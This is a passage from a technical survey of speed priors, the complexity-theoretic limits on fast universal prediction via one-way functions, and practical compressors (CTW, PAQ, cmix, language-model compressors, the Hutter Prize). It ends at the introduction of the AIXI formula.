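The regret argument carries over almost unchanged to any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, meaning that $n$ bits take at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. The program's weight in $S_{Kt}$ is at least $2^{-\ell}/n^k$, so the total loss is at most $\ell+k\log_2 n$ bits. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this limit is 140 bits on the first million bits of data and 160 on the first billion, compared with 100 under the universal prior. The number of wrong guesses has the same limit. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes length twice as heavily, which raises the limits to about 240 and 260. Both speed priors therefore learn such sequences, although their bounds, unlike the universal prior's, grow slowly with the data.

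For random sources, the two priors differ more. Filan and colleagues prove that $S_{Kt}$ predicts well whenever a polynomial-time program can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. Their bound on excess errors has the same form as Hutter's bound for the universal prior, $2H+2\sqrt{EH}$, where $E$ is the expected number of errors for a predictor that knows the source. But $H$, which is constant for the universal prior, may grow in proportion to $\log n$ for $S_{Kt}$, where $n$ is the number of bits predicted. The excess errors are then at most on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$, a fraction of the data that approaches zero as $n$ grows.

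The same proof fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$. A program has to read coin flips to produce random-looking data. These flips count towards its length, and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes each one twice. The proof therefore shows only that the prior's probability for $x$ is at least about $\mu(x)^2$, instead of about $\mu(x)$, where $\mu$ is the true source. For a fair coin, this bound allows a loss of two bits per toss, while always predicting one half loses only one.

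Whether $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predicts random sources badly still seems to be an open question. Filan and colleagues suspect that it does, and a rough calculation suggests the same. If $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ is close to $\mu(x)^2$, its predictions for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time come from squaring the two probabilities, which gives 0.49 and 0.09. Rescaling these to add up to one gives about 0.84 for heads. The predictor would still guess heads every time, which is the best guess, but it would be permanently overconfident.

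### What they cost to compute

Both priors are computable, in the sense that an algorithm can approximate them to any chosen relative accuracy. The upper bounds on the time required are enormous:

| | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of $n$ bits | doubly exponential, $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ | exponential, $2^{O(n)}$ |
| Beginnings of a polynomial-time sequence | exponential in a polynomial of $n$ | polynomial in $n$ |

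$S_{Kt}$ has the better prediction guarantee but worse bounds on computing time. The bounds differ because $S_{\text{Fast}}$ penalizes program length twice, while $S_{Kt}$ penalizes it once. To approximate either prior, an algorithm runs the phases in order, adds up the weights of the programs that print $x$, and stops when the remaining programs can't change the total much. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, everything after phase $k$ adds at most $2^{-k}$, so about $2n$ phases are enough. For $S_{Kt}$, there may be many programs longer than $k$ bits, and the only further penalty on them is for the time they need to read their own bits. Together they could add about $1/k$. Since $S_{Kt}(x)$ may be as small as $2^{-n}$, the algorithm might need more than $2^n$ phases, and phase $k$ takes about $2^k$ steps. For a 20-bit string, this means roughly 40 phases for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and over a million for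 $S_{Kt}$.

The polynomial bound in the table is less encouraging than it looks because it contains a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about $10^{60}$.

Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate either prior. The proof adapts Putnam's diagonal argument to polynomial time. If such an algorithm existed, a polynomial-time program could use it to generate a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one the algorithm predicts. The prior should make only about $\log n$ errors on the first $n$ bits of this sequence, but the approximation would get every bit wrong. A wide gap remains between this result and the exponential upper bounds.

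Quantum computers would make computing a speed prior only somewhat faster. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider a speed prior restricted to $n$-bit programs. Quantum counting could reduce the number of program runs from about $2^n$ to about $2^{n/2}$. They also try for an exponential speedup, but the probabilities to be measured can be as small as $2^{-n}$, and estimating probabilities that small takes exponentially many trials.

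### Is the penalty a belief or a convenience?

Schmidhuber intends the penalty as a belief about the world. He postulates that the total prior probability of everything that takes longer than $t$ steps to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$. He argues that a deterministic program may be generating the whole history of the universe, and that whatever runs the program probably has limited resources. Running all programs in phases takes the least computation to produce every possible universe, so an observer should expect to live in a universe from an early phase.

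Schmidhuber draws three predictions from this. He predicts that the universe has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ of lasting $2^n$ times longer than it has lasted so far, that a short, fast program determines radioactive decay, which only looks random, and that large-scale quantum computing will not work well. The prediction about quantum computing is the easiest to test, while he concedes that the claim of a hidden pattern in radioactive decay may be impossible to refute within any fixed time.

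The argument assumes much more than Solomonoff's theorem, which requires only that the source's probabilities be computable and allows the source to be truly random. The argument also assumes that whatever is slow to compute on the reference machine takes a lot of resources in nature. A computer may need months to simulate one second of a turbulent river, and it is hard to see why that should make the river less probable.

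For ordinary data, though, the time penalty in $S_{Kt}$ is fairly mild, because it grows only logarithmically with running time. An explanation that takes $10^{30}$ steps is penalized only 100 bits for them, and predicting a few kilobytes of data well easily makes up for that. The penalty becomes decisive when running time grows exponentially with the data. A program that needs $2^n$ steps to print $n$ bits is penalized $n$ bits for its time, so including it in the mixture doesn't guarantee better predictions than coin-flipping. In effect, $S_{Kt}$ assumes that useful explanations run faster than this. That assumption could fail for data from a large quantum computer, since most computer scientists think that an ordinary computer would need exponential time to calculate some of the probabilities involved.

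The speed priors are hard to justify as a practical concession to the limits of our computers, because one of them may take doubly exponential time. That justification would keep the universal prior as the right standard, in line with Solomonoff's description of algorithmic probability, quoted by Neth, as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Most of the computation comes from the number of programs, which the time penalty does not reduce. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and a computer performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run all of them for one step each. A practical predictor has to leave out most short programs, including the fast ones, or find a way to add up their predictions without running them one by one.

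## Could a fast algorithm match the time-limited ideal?

Finding a program that prints the data can take far longer than checking one, which takes a single run. This is true even if the program is short and runs in a fraction of a second, because there may be no better way to find it than to try all the others. A time limit, like the speed priors' penalty, does little to shorten this search.

If programs are limited in memory instead of time, computing the universal prior over them takes only a constant multiple of that memory, as Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) point out in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*. The computer can run the programs one after another in the same memory, but their running times add up, and the whole computation may take exponential time.

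A fast predictor would not need to find the program if it could compute the mixture's predictions another way. Whether it can do so in general depends on whether secure cryptography is possible.

### A short program that is too hard to find

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its code takes 1,000 bits on the reference machine. The code and seed together form a program of about 1,256 bits, so a universal prior limited to fast programs loses at most about 1,256 bits on the whole sequence.

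Nearly all of that loss comes at the start. The mixture also contains a very short program that copies coin flips to the output, which gives any $n$ bits a probability of about $2^{-n}$. This program outweighs the generator for roughly the first 1,256 bits, so the mixture's predictions stay close to one half. By then the data have almost certainly eliminated every wrong seed. The generator with the right seed then has most of the weight, so the mixture predicts the remaining 998,744 bits almost perfectly.

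No fast predictor can do this if the generator is secure. Suppose a fast predictor regularly saved 100 bits on the generator's output, losing 999,900 bits instead of a million. Its probabilities for all million-bit strings add up to at most one, so it can save 100 bits or more on at most one string in $2^{100}$. Coin flips would almost never produce such a string. Anyone could therefore tell the generator's output from coin flips by running the predictor and checking its loss, so the generator would not be secure. Every fast predictor must therefore lose very nearly one bit per symbol, however much of the sequence it has read.

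Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that such a string is not random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that showing this may take something like an exhaustive search for the seed. At $10^{18}$ seeds a second, searching all $2^{256}$ would take about $4\times10^{51}$ years. Knowing the generator's code would not help, because a secure generator must withstand attackers who know everything except the seed.

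Putnam's diagonal argument needs a new sequence for each predictor, and each sequence takes longer to generate than its predictor takes to run. A single secure pseudorandom generator defeats all fast predictors, including many that run for much longer than it does. However, the generator argument assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved.

### One-way functions

The assumption is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example. A computer can do it quickly, but nobody has published a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

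*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) gives the standard definition of a one-way function. A function $f$ is one-way if some algorithm computes it in polynomial time, but every randomized polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of inverting it. Here, inverting means being given $f(x)$ for a random $n$-bit input $x$ and finding any input with that output, not necessarily $x$. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. It is therefore not enough for $f$ to be very hard to invert in a few cases. If a fast algorithm can invert $f$ for one random input in a hundred, $f$ is not one-way.

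A secure generator is a one-way function, since anyone who could work back from its output to a seed could recognize the output as the generator's. It is much harder to prove that a secure generator can be built from any one-way function, but Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues did so in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (1999).

Cryptographers have many candidate one-way functions, based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices, but no proof that any of them is one-way. Such a proof would also establish that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In their October 2026 survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira still treat the existence of one-way functions as an open question, though they call the nonexistence of such functions "seemingly implausible".

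### Universal extrapolation

Let $M_T$ be the universal prior with the reference machine stopped after $T$ steps. Impagliazzo and Levin state that one-way functions do not exist if and only if a fast algorithm can estimate $M_T$ on typical data. The algorithm takes a string $y$, the time limit $T$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and runs in time polynomial in $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the length of $y$. When $y$ comes from any source that a program can sample in time $T$, the estimate must be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value, except with probability proportional to $\varepsilon$. The algorithm doesn't need a description of the source.

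Dividing the estimate for $x1$ by the estimate for $x$ then gives a prediction. Unlike the computable lower bounds on $M$, these estimates have limited error in both directions. Impagliazzo and Levin call this kind of prediction universal extrapolation.

If universal extrapolation is possible, one-way functions cannot exist, because the extrapolation algorithm would recognize the output of any pseudorandom generator. Impagliazzo and Levin prove the converse by using an algorithm that inverts functions to estimate how many sequences of coin flips make the machine print $x$. Suppose $M_T(x)=2^{-20}$, so that about one in a million sequences prints $x$. A random sample of 1,000 sequences will probably contain none of these, while a sample of several million probably will contain one. A short hashing formula can describe a sample of any size without listing it. The inverter searches larger and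 larger samples for a sequence that prints $x$, and the size at which it first succeeds gives $M_T(x)$ to within a factor of eight, for at least two-thirds of the possible formulas. A refinement reduces the factor to $1+\varepsilon$.

The inverter works only on average, for outputs that the machine produces from random input, but dominance lets the theorem cover unknown sources. If a 10-bit program samples the source, any set of strings is at most 1,024 times as probable under the source as under $M_T$. An inverter that fails once in a billion times on the machine's own output therefore fails at most about once in a million times on data from the source.

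Whether cryptography or universal extrapolation is possible may also depend on input length. A function might be hard to invert for inputs of a thousand to a million bits, easy from there to a trillion, then hard again, and so on forever. Neither cryptography nor universal extrapolation would then work at every length. The standard definition of a one-way function requires security at all sufficiently large lengths, but Impagliazzo and Levin's theorem also counts functions that are secure only at infinitely many lengths. They conclude that cryptography and universal extrapolation exclude each other separately in each range of lengths, so a given level of technology allows exactly one of them.

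### Measuring how far a string can be compressed

Liu and Pass found that computing time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, an apparently different problem, is hard under almost the same conditions. This complexity, $K^t(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. It sets a fixed time limit, whereas Levin's $Kt$ adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Exhaustive search can compute $K^t(x)$, but takes exponential time.

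They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average", meaning that for some polynomial $p$, every randomized polynomial-time algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of all $n$-bit strings, for every sufficiently large $n$. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit of at least $(1+\varepsilon)n$ steps, with $\varepsilon$ a positive constant, including limits that give a program barely enough time to print its output.

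This weak form of hardness is the most we can expect if approximate answers count. Few strings are compressible, so an algorithm that always answers $n$ is nearly right for over 99.9 per cent of strings. The only difficulty is recognizing the compressible ones. Liu and Pass show that if one-way functions exist, even estimating $K^t$ to within $d\log n$ bits is mildly hard for every constant $d$.

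The proof that hardness of $K^t$ gives a one-way function constructs the function explicitly. Its input is a length $\ell$ and a string of bits. The function runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t(n)$ steps, then outputs $\ell$ and whatever the program printed. Inverting it on $(\ell,x)$ means finding an $\ell$-bit program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps. Anyone who could do that could try $\ell=1,2,3$ and so on, and the first length that worked would be $K^t(x)$.

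The other direction starts from the pseudorandom example. The million-bit sequence has a $K^t$ of at most about 1,256, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a $K^t$ near a million, so an algorithm that always computed $K^t$ correctly would tell them apart. But the generator has only $2^{256}$ outputs among $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings, so an algorithm could be right on most strings and still wrong on every output. Liu and Pass therefore build a generator whose output is only a few multiples of $\log n$ bits longer than its seed and preserves most of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough share of all strings that an algorithm with few errors can't be wrong on all of them.

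The conditions of the two theorems differ in several ways:

| | Impagliazzo and Levin | Liu and Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate $M_T(y)$ to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ | Compute $K^t(x)$ |
| Data | Any source that a program can sample in time $T$ | Uniformly random $n$-bit strings |
| Errors of the best fast algorithms, without one-way functions | A fraction proportional to $\varepsilon$ | Less than $1/p(n)$, for any chosen polynomial $p$ |
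| Lengths at which they succeed | All, if no function is one-way even at infinitely many lengths | Infinitely many |

### Stronger assumptions and weaker goals

Later researchers have found many other problems whose hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) lists several. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam showed that one such problem is approximating ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, which puts no time limit on programs, for strings from a source that is easy to sample. The barrier therefore remains even when compression is measured without a time limit.

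Even if all cryptography could be broken, no one knows how to predict every fast source quickly. According to Goldberg and colleagues, known methods of universal extrapolation take time exponential in the "computational depth" of the data so far, which is roughly how many more bits are needed to describe the data with a time limit than without one. For some sources with an $s$-bit program, this depth is proportional to $s$.

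Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) avoid this problem by making a stronger assumption. Goldberg and colleagues explain that if a fast algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity for every string, not just most, then a time-bounded version of Solomonoff induction also runs in polynomial time. However, the proved data requirement is large. Suppose a source has a 1,000-bit program, and we want predictions within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90 per cent of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about a million bits of data for exact Solomonoff induction and about $10^{14}$ for the fast version. A simpler version needs about as little data as the ideal, but its running time grows very quickly as the permitted share of bad predictions shrinks.

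Lowering the required accuracy doesn't avoid the barrier either. Goldberg and colleagues compare five goals for a general-purpose learner, of which universal extrapolation is the most ambitious. The least ambitious is to guess the output of a hidden circuit slightly more often than chance, averaged over circuits and inputs that fast programs generate. Achieving even this would mean that one-way functions don't exist. Such functions can be used to build a circuit with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and a learner that guessed 51 per cent of those outputs correctly would show that they weren't random.

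### Data that are not like ciphertext

These theorems concern predictors that must work for every fast source, so they do not imply that any particular natural source is hard to predict. Encrypted files and internet traffic are real data with short, fast explanations that should be too hard to find, but there is no general reason to expect the same of the regularities in English prose or weather records. Liu and Pass's theorem applies even less directly to ordinary data, because it averages over uniformly random strings, almost all of which have no structure to discover. Goldberg and colleagues therefore see no conflict with the success of machine learning, which exploits regularities in narrower families of data and is not known to break standard cryptography.

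Fast algorithms can predict some restricted classes of sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives polynomial-time predictors for highly repetitive sequences, including those in which a small finite automaton can compute any symbol from its position. An example is the sequence whose $n$th symbol shows whether $n$ has an odd number of ones in binary. It begins 0110100110010110 and never settles into a repeating cycle, but a two-state automaton generates it. For sufficiently repetitive sequences, some of these predictors run in time only slightly more than proportional to the length of the data, and the number of mistakes they make grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that length.

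Hirahara and Nanashima also give a general test for which sources are predictable that needs no cryptographic assumptions. They divide the sequence into short blocks, with lengths proportional to the logarithm of the total length. For each block, they count the bits that a fast program needs to produce it if the program can read all the earlier blocks. As Goldberg and colleagues describe the result, a fast predictor with a fixed level of accuracy exists exactly when the total of these counts is, on average, little more than the loss of a predictor that knows the source.

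The pseudorandom sequence fails this test. Suppose the blocks are 200 bits long. A fast program can't recover the seed from the earlier blocks, and including the 256-bit seed in the program takes more bits than writing out the block. The 5,000 blocks therefore take about a million bits, whereas a predictor with the generator built in, but not the seed, would lose only 256.

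## How do practical compressors compute Bayesian mixtures?

Context tree weighting (CTW), published by Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens in 1995, adds up the predictions of an enormous number of models exactly, without running them one by one. It can do this because each model predicts the next bit from only a limited number of the bits just before it. Carnap accepted much the same restriction in his reply to Putnam. Today's record-holding compressors give up exact Bayesian averaging to combine a wider range of models, including neural networks.

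### One coin of unknown bias

The simplest model in CTW's class is a coin whose bias nobody knows. To predict it, CTW uses the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the KT estimator gives a 1 the probability

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

On the sequence 001, the first 0 gets probability 1/2, the second gets 3/4, and the 1 gets 1/6. The whole sequence therefore gets $1/2\times3/4\times1/6=1/16$, a loss of 4 bits. The sequences 010 and 100 also get 1/16, since the probability the estimator gives a sequence depends only on how many 0s and 1s it contains.

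As *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) explains, adding one half to each count already gives the prediction of a Bayesian mixture. The hypotheses are all the possible biases, and the prior, a Beta(½, ½) distribution, somewhat favors biases near 0 and 1. A uniform prior gives Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count instead.

On any $n$ bits, the KT estimator's code length exceeds that of the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight by at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits. The logarithm arises because $n$ observed bits determine a bias only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and writing a number to that precision takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits.

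### Weighing every tree at once

In most data the next bit depends on recent bits, so one coin is not enough. A context tree uses several coins and selects one based on the most recent bits, with the number of bits varying by context. For example, a tree can have three contexts: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 00, or the last two bits were 10. Each context has its own coin and its own KT estimator. If contexts can be at most $D$ bits long, there are 458,330 possible trees for $D=5$. For $D=48$, the number of trees has about 50 trillion digits.

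CTW keeps counts for every context of up to $D$ bits that has occurred. Let $P_e^s$ be the probability that the KT estimator gives to the bits that followed context $s$. Starting from the longest contexts, the algorithm computes a weighted probability for each context:

$$P_w^s=\begin{cases}P_e^s & \text{if } s \text{ has } D \text{ bits,}\\[2pt] \tfrac12P_e^s+\tfrac12P_w^{0s}P_w^{1s} & \text{if } s \text{ is shorter.}\end{cases}$$

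The contexts $0s$ and $1s$ each extend $s$ by one earlier bit. $P_e^s$ models all the bits that followed $s$ as tosses of one coin, while the product splits them according to that earlier bit. The calculation ends at the empty context, the root of the tree. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) proves that the value there is exactly the Bayesian mixture over all trees of depth up to $D$. Multiplying out the recursion would give one term for each tree. CTW keeps the recursion factored, which takes less computation, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ is quicker to compute than $ac+ad+bc+bd$.

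The factors of $1/2$ in the recursion determine the prior, which is the same as if a fair coin were tossed at each node above the maximum depth $D$ to decide whether to split it. The three-context tree has five nodes, so its prior weight is $1/32$ when $D$ is more than 2. This weight has the form of Solomonoff's $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of a description that uses one bit per node, so small trees get more weight than large ones.

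For an example small enough to work by hand, take $D=1$ and the bits 010101, on which Laplace's rule did worse than guessing. Suppose the bit before them was a 1.

| Context | Bits that followed it | KT probability |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 010101 | 5/1024 |
| last bit was 0 | 111 | 5/16 |
| last bit was 1 | 000 | 5/16 |

The root value is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{1024}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}=\tfrac{105}{2048},$$

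a loss of 4.3 bits, compared with 7.1 for Laplace's rule. The tree with two contexts contributes 100 of the 105 parts, so it now has a weight of 20/21. It gives 0 a probability of 7/8 as the next bit, the single coin gives it 1/2, and the weighted average is 6/7. *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (2012) shows that CTW's prediction always has this form, a weighted sum of KT predictions from the nodes of the tree. After a thousand alternating bits, CTW has lost only about 12 bits.

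### What CTW guarantees, and which patterns it misses

A new bit changes the counts in only $D+1$ contexts, from the empty context to the $D$-bit one. CTW therefore takes time proportional to $D$ for each bit. With $D=48$, each bit requires 49 small updates. The time for a whole file is proportional to its length.

The usual regret argument gives a bound against every tree in the class. For a tree with $k$ contexts, and with the best biases for the data, CTW's regret on $n$ bits (with $n$ at least $k$) is at most

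$$(2k-1)+k\left(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac nk+1\right)\text{ bits.}$$

The part in the first bracket accounts for not knowing the shape of the tree, and the rest for not knowing the biases. For the three-context tree and a million bits of data, the bound is about 36 bits. Like the bound for the universal prior, it holds for every individual sequence.

*A probabilistic top-down parser for minimalist grammars* (2010) gives a broader result for stationary ergodic sources, whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in any one long sample. CTW's average loss approaches the source's entropy rate, which is the loss per symbol that would remain if the source were known. For sources with unlimited memory, this requires a tree whose depth can grow.

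A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but as far as anyone can tell, no context makes a 1 more likely than a 0 among them. CTW therefore uses about one bit per digit, whatever its depth and however many digits it processes.

With a fixed depth, CTW also fails to fully learn some much simpler patterns. The sequence 0110100110010110…, which a two-state automaton generates, contains contexts of every length that are followed sometimes by 0 and sometimes by 1, so CTW keeps losing a small amount per bit on it for any value of $D$. It also cannot check that a run of zeros is followed by an equally long run of ones when the runs are longer than $D$.

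### Mixing by learned weights

English text has regularities that the last few characters don't reveal. The next word may depend on a word several places back, and an entry in a table may depend on the entry above it. PAQ, a family of compressors that the American programmer Matt Mahoney began, has a separate model for each of many such contexts. Each model predicts the next bit, and a small neural network combines the predictions:

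$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is model $i$'s probability of a 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum back into a probability. After each bit $y$, the program adds $\eta\,(y-p)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ to each weight, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The weights can be negative and can sum to more than one.

Suppose two models each assign probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1. Any Bayesian average of them is also 0.9. With both weights equal to 1, PAQ's formula gives 0.988, which is right if the models rely on independent evidence. If they rely on the same evidence, 0.988 is overconfident, and 0s will occur more often than predicted, which will push the weights down. With a learning rate of 0.01, each weight rises by about 0.0003 after a 1 and falls by about 0.022 after a 0.

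A Bayesian mixture of whole models also tends to settle on one of them. If one model encodes the data using 0.01 fewer bits per input bit than another, then after 10,000 input bits the odds in its favor have grown by a factor of $2^{100}$, even if the other model predicts every table in the file better. The regret bound still holds, but it only guarantees nearly the performance of the best single model. PAQ can beat all its models by combining their predictions. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) keeps the Bayesian form and enlarges the class of hypotheses so that the preferred model can change partway through the data, but it still chooses between predictions instead of adding up their evidence.

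PAQ's mixture is therefore not Bayesian. It has no prior over sources, its weights are not probabilities, and dominance does not apply. But because the log loss is a convex function of the weights, a suitable learning rate guarantees that the mixer's excess loss over the best fixed weights grows no faster than about $\sqrt n$. This bound is much weaker than the constant regret of a Bayesian mixture, but the best fixed weights are a stronger benchmark than the single best model, which is the benchmark for Bayesian regret.

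Byron Knoll's cmix program extends the approach with more models, including a recurrent neural network that learns as it processes the data. Bellard (2019) observed in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors of the time used neural networks mainly to mix the statistics of many hand-coded models.

### The Wikipedia benchmark and its prize

*Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney) ranks compressors on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The ranking counts the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file, so a program can't win by containing the text. The table adds two results from 2026. One is for the compressor that *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes, and the other is for the entry that *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports as the leader in September.

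| Program | Main method | Total size (MB) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 |
| CTW 0.1 | context tree weighting | 212.0 | 1.70 |
| paq8px | learned mixing | 125.1 | 1.00 |
| cmix v21 | learned mixing | 108.2 | 0.87 |
| nncp v3.2 | transformer | 107.3 | 0.86 |
| tufazip | transformer | 105.4 | 0.84 |
| fx2-cmix-transformer | variant of cmix | about 97 | about 0.78 |

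The advantage of learned mixing over Bayesian averaging explains only part of the gap between CTW and paq8px, because paq8px also ran with about 28 GB of memory, compared with 144 MB for the CTW program, and has models designed for text. Stronger compression also takes much longer. cmix takes about a week to compress enwik9, whereas gzip takes less than two minutes.

The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter funds, pays for improvements on the same file but tightly limits entries to 10 GB of memory, about 50 hours, and no graphics processors. According to the prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record is 110,793,128 bytes. Kaido Orav and Knoll set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, which won €7,950 for a result 1.59 per cent smaller than the previous record.

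It is hard to know how much of such an improvement comes from better prediction in general, because the Hutter Prize rules allow a program that works only on enwik9. *fx2-cmix* lists a special transformation for Wikipedia's format and a new order for the articles among the changes that produced the record. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9, though PAQ8 does not appear to be.

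Hidden test files are the obvious remedy, and *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) used them. Its organizers divided sixteen files of different kinds into a public training set and a hidden test set, limited memory to 8 GB and the decompressor to 1 MB, and evaluated 117 valid entries. The programs with the most elaborate models produced the smallest files and took longest, while simpler ones did best on scores that rewarded speed. Several entries also matched or beat established compressors on four large datasets from outside the contest, which is better evidence of general predictive ability than a further 1% reduction in the compressed size of enwik9.

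### Language models as compressors

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so with arithmetic coding it is a compressor. Delétang and colleagues made the point vividly in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using Chinchilla, a model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. It had learned mostly from text, but it also compressed images and audio better than formats designed for them:

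| Data | Chinchilla, weights not counted | Standard compressor | Chinchilla, weights counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (enwik9) | 8.3% of raw size | gzip, 32.3% | about 14,000% |
| Image patches | 43.4% | PNG, 58.5% | about 14,000% |
| Speech | 16.4% | FLAC, 30.3% | about 14,000% |

The last column follows from the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 140 GB, 140 times the gigabyte of data. On text, Chinchilla saves about 0.24 bytes per byte compared with gzip, so it would have to compress about 580 GB before the saving equalled the size of the weights. Compared with a compressor that reduces text to 9.7 per cent of its original size, Chinchilla would have to compress about 10,000 GB.

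Even without counting the weights, Chinchilla's compression rate is hard to compare with cmix's. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it had already seen much of the text in enwik9. On the other hand, *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) notes that the model compressed the file in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. It could not use earlier pieces to predict later ones, while cmix can use all the preceding text in the file.

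Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to compress data well even when their weights count towards the compressed size. They trained transformers on 165 GB of raw bytes of text, images or audio, and on every combination of the three, then compressed a gigabyte of each kind from sources outside the training data. With weights included, models with only millions of parameters beat gzip and LZMA2, and even the specialised formats PNG, JPEG-XL and FLAC. The best model compressed the audio to 49 per cent of its original size, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC.

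These small models compressed several kinds of data well if their training had covered them, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had never seen. For example, a model trained only on text compressed audio very little. CTW starts with no knowledge of text or audio and learns short-range statistics from the file itself, so the transformers' advantage comes largely from what they learned in training. Chinchilla's results on images and speech suggest that scale helps with transfer, but Chinchilla is thousands of times too large for its savings on a gigabyte of data to offset its own size.

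Recent work has reduced the overhead but not eliminated it. Tsai (2026) used existing language models, with no further training, to compress enwik9 to about 18 per cent of its original size, counting the model. That is much smaller than gzip's output but nearly twice the size of the best specialized entry. *Nacrith* (2026) uses a small language model and reports 0.94 bits per byte on the first 100 million bytes of the same Wikipedia file, not counting the model's weights. It needed only 0.72 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training ended, so memorized text can't fully explain the compression.

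### Learning while compressing

For a single large file, it seems to matter more whether the network keeps learning during compression. The compressor *ts_zip* uses a language model with 169 million fixed parameters, pretrained mostly on English text, and compresses enwik9 to 135.4 MB, not counting the model. The compressor *tufazip*, by He, uses a transformer of similar size, with 163 million parameters, but trains it on the file during compression. It reaches 105.4 MB with everything counted, including 4.33 MB for a smaller pretrained network that supplies the starting weights. The decompressor repeats the same training steps, so the final weights don't have to be sent. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, reports that each run takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 processors, and that a dozen hybrid compressors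 do better by combining a neural network with other models.

A language model with fixed weights is not built as a Bayesian mixture. It assigns a probability to every sequence, but nobody has listed its hypotheses or given them prior weights, so there is no bound on how many more bits it may need to encode a sequence than a given source would. Averaging its probability for the whole sequence with CTW's provides a bound. The average needs at most one bit more than the better of the two, so CTW's guarantee still holds to within one extra bit.

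Training on the file doesn't make tufazip Bayesian either. A Bayesian version would keep a weight for every possible setting of the 163 million parameters and, after each token, multiply that weight by the probability the setting had assigned to the token. Gradient descent keeps a single setting and adjusts it slightly. It can move away from a setting that would have predicted later pages better, and no known theorem limits its loss relative to the best setting.

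## How is the ideal turned into an agent that acts?

Unlike a predictor's guesses, an agent's actions change the data, so the agent has to predict what would follow from each possible action before choosing one. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction to this problem. It averages over every program that could be its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff induction, and the versions researchers have run replace its mixture over programs with a much smaller one.

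### AIXI in one formula

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. If the agent's life lasts $m$ cycles, AIXI's action in cycle $t$ is

$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

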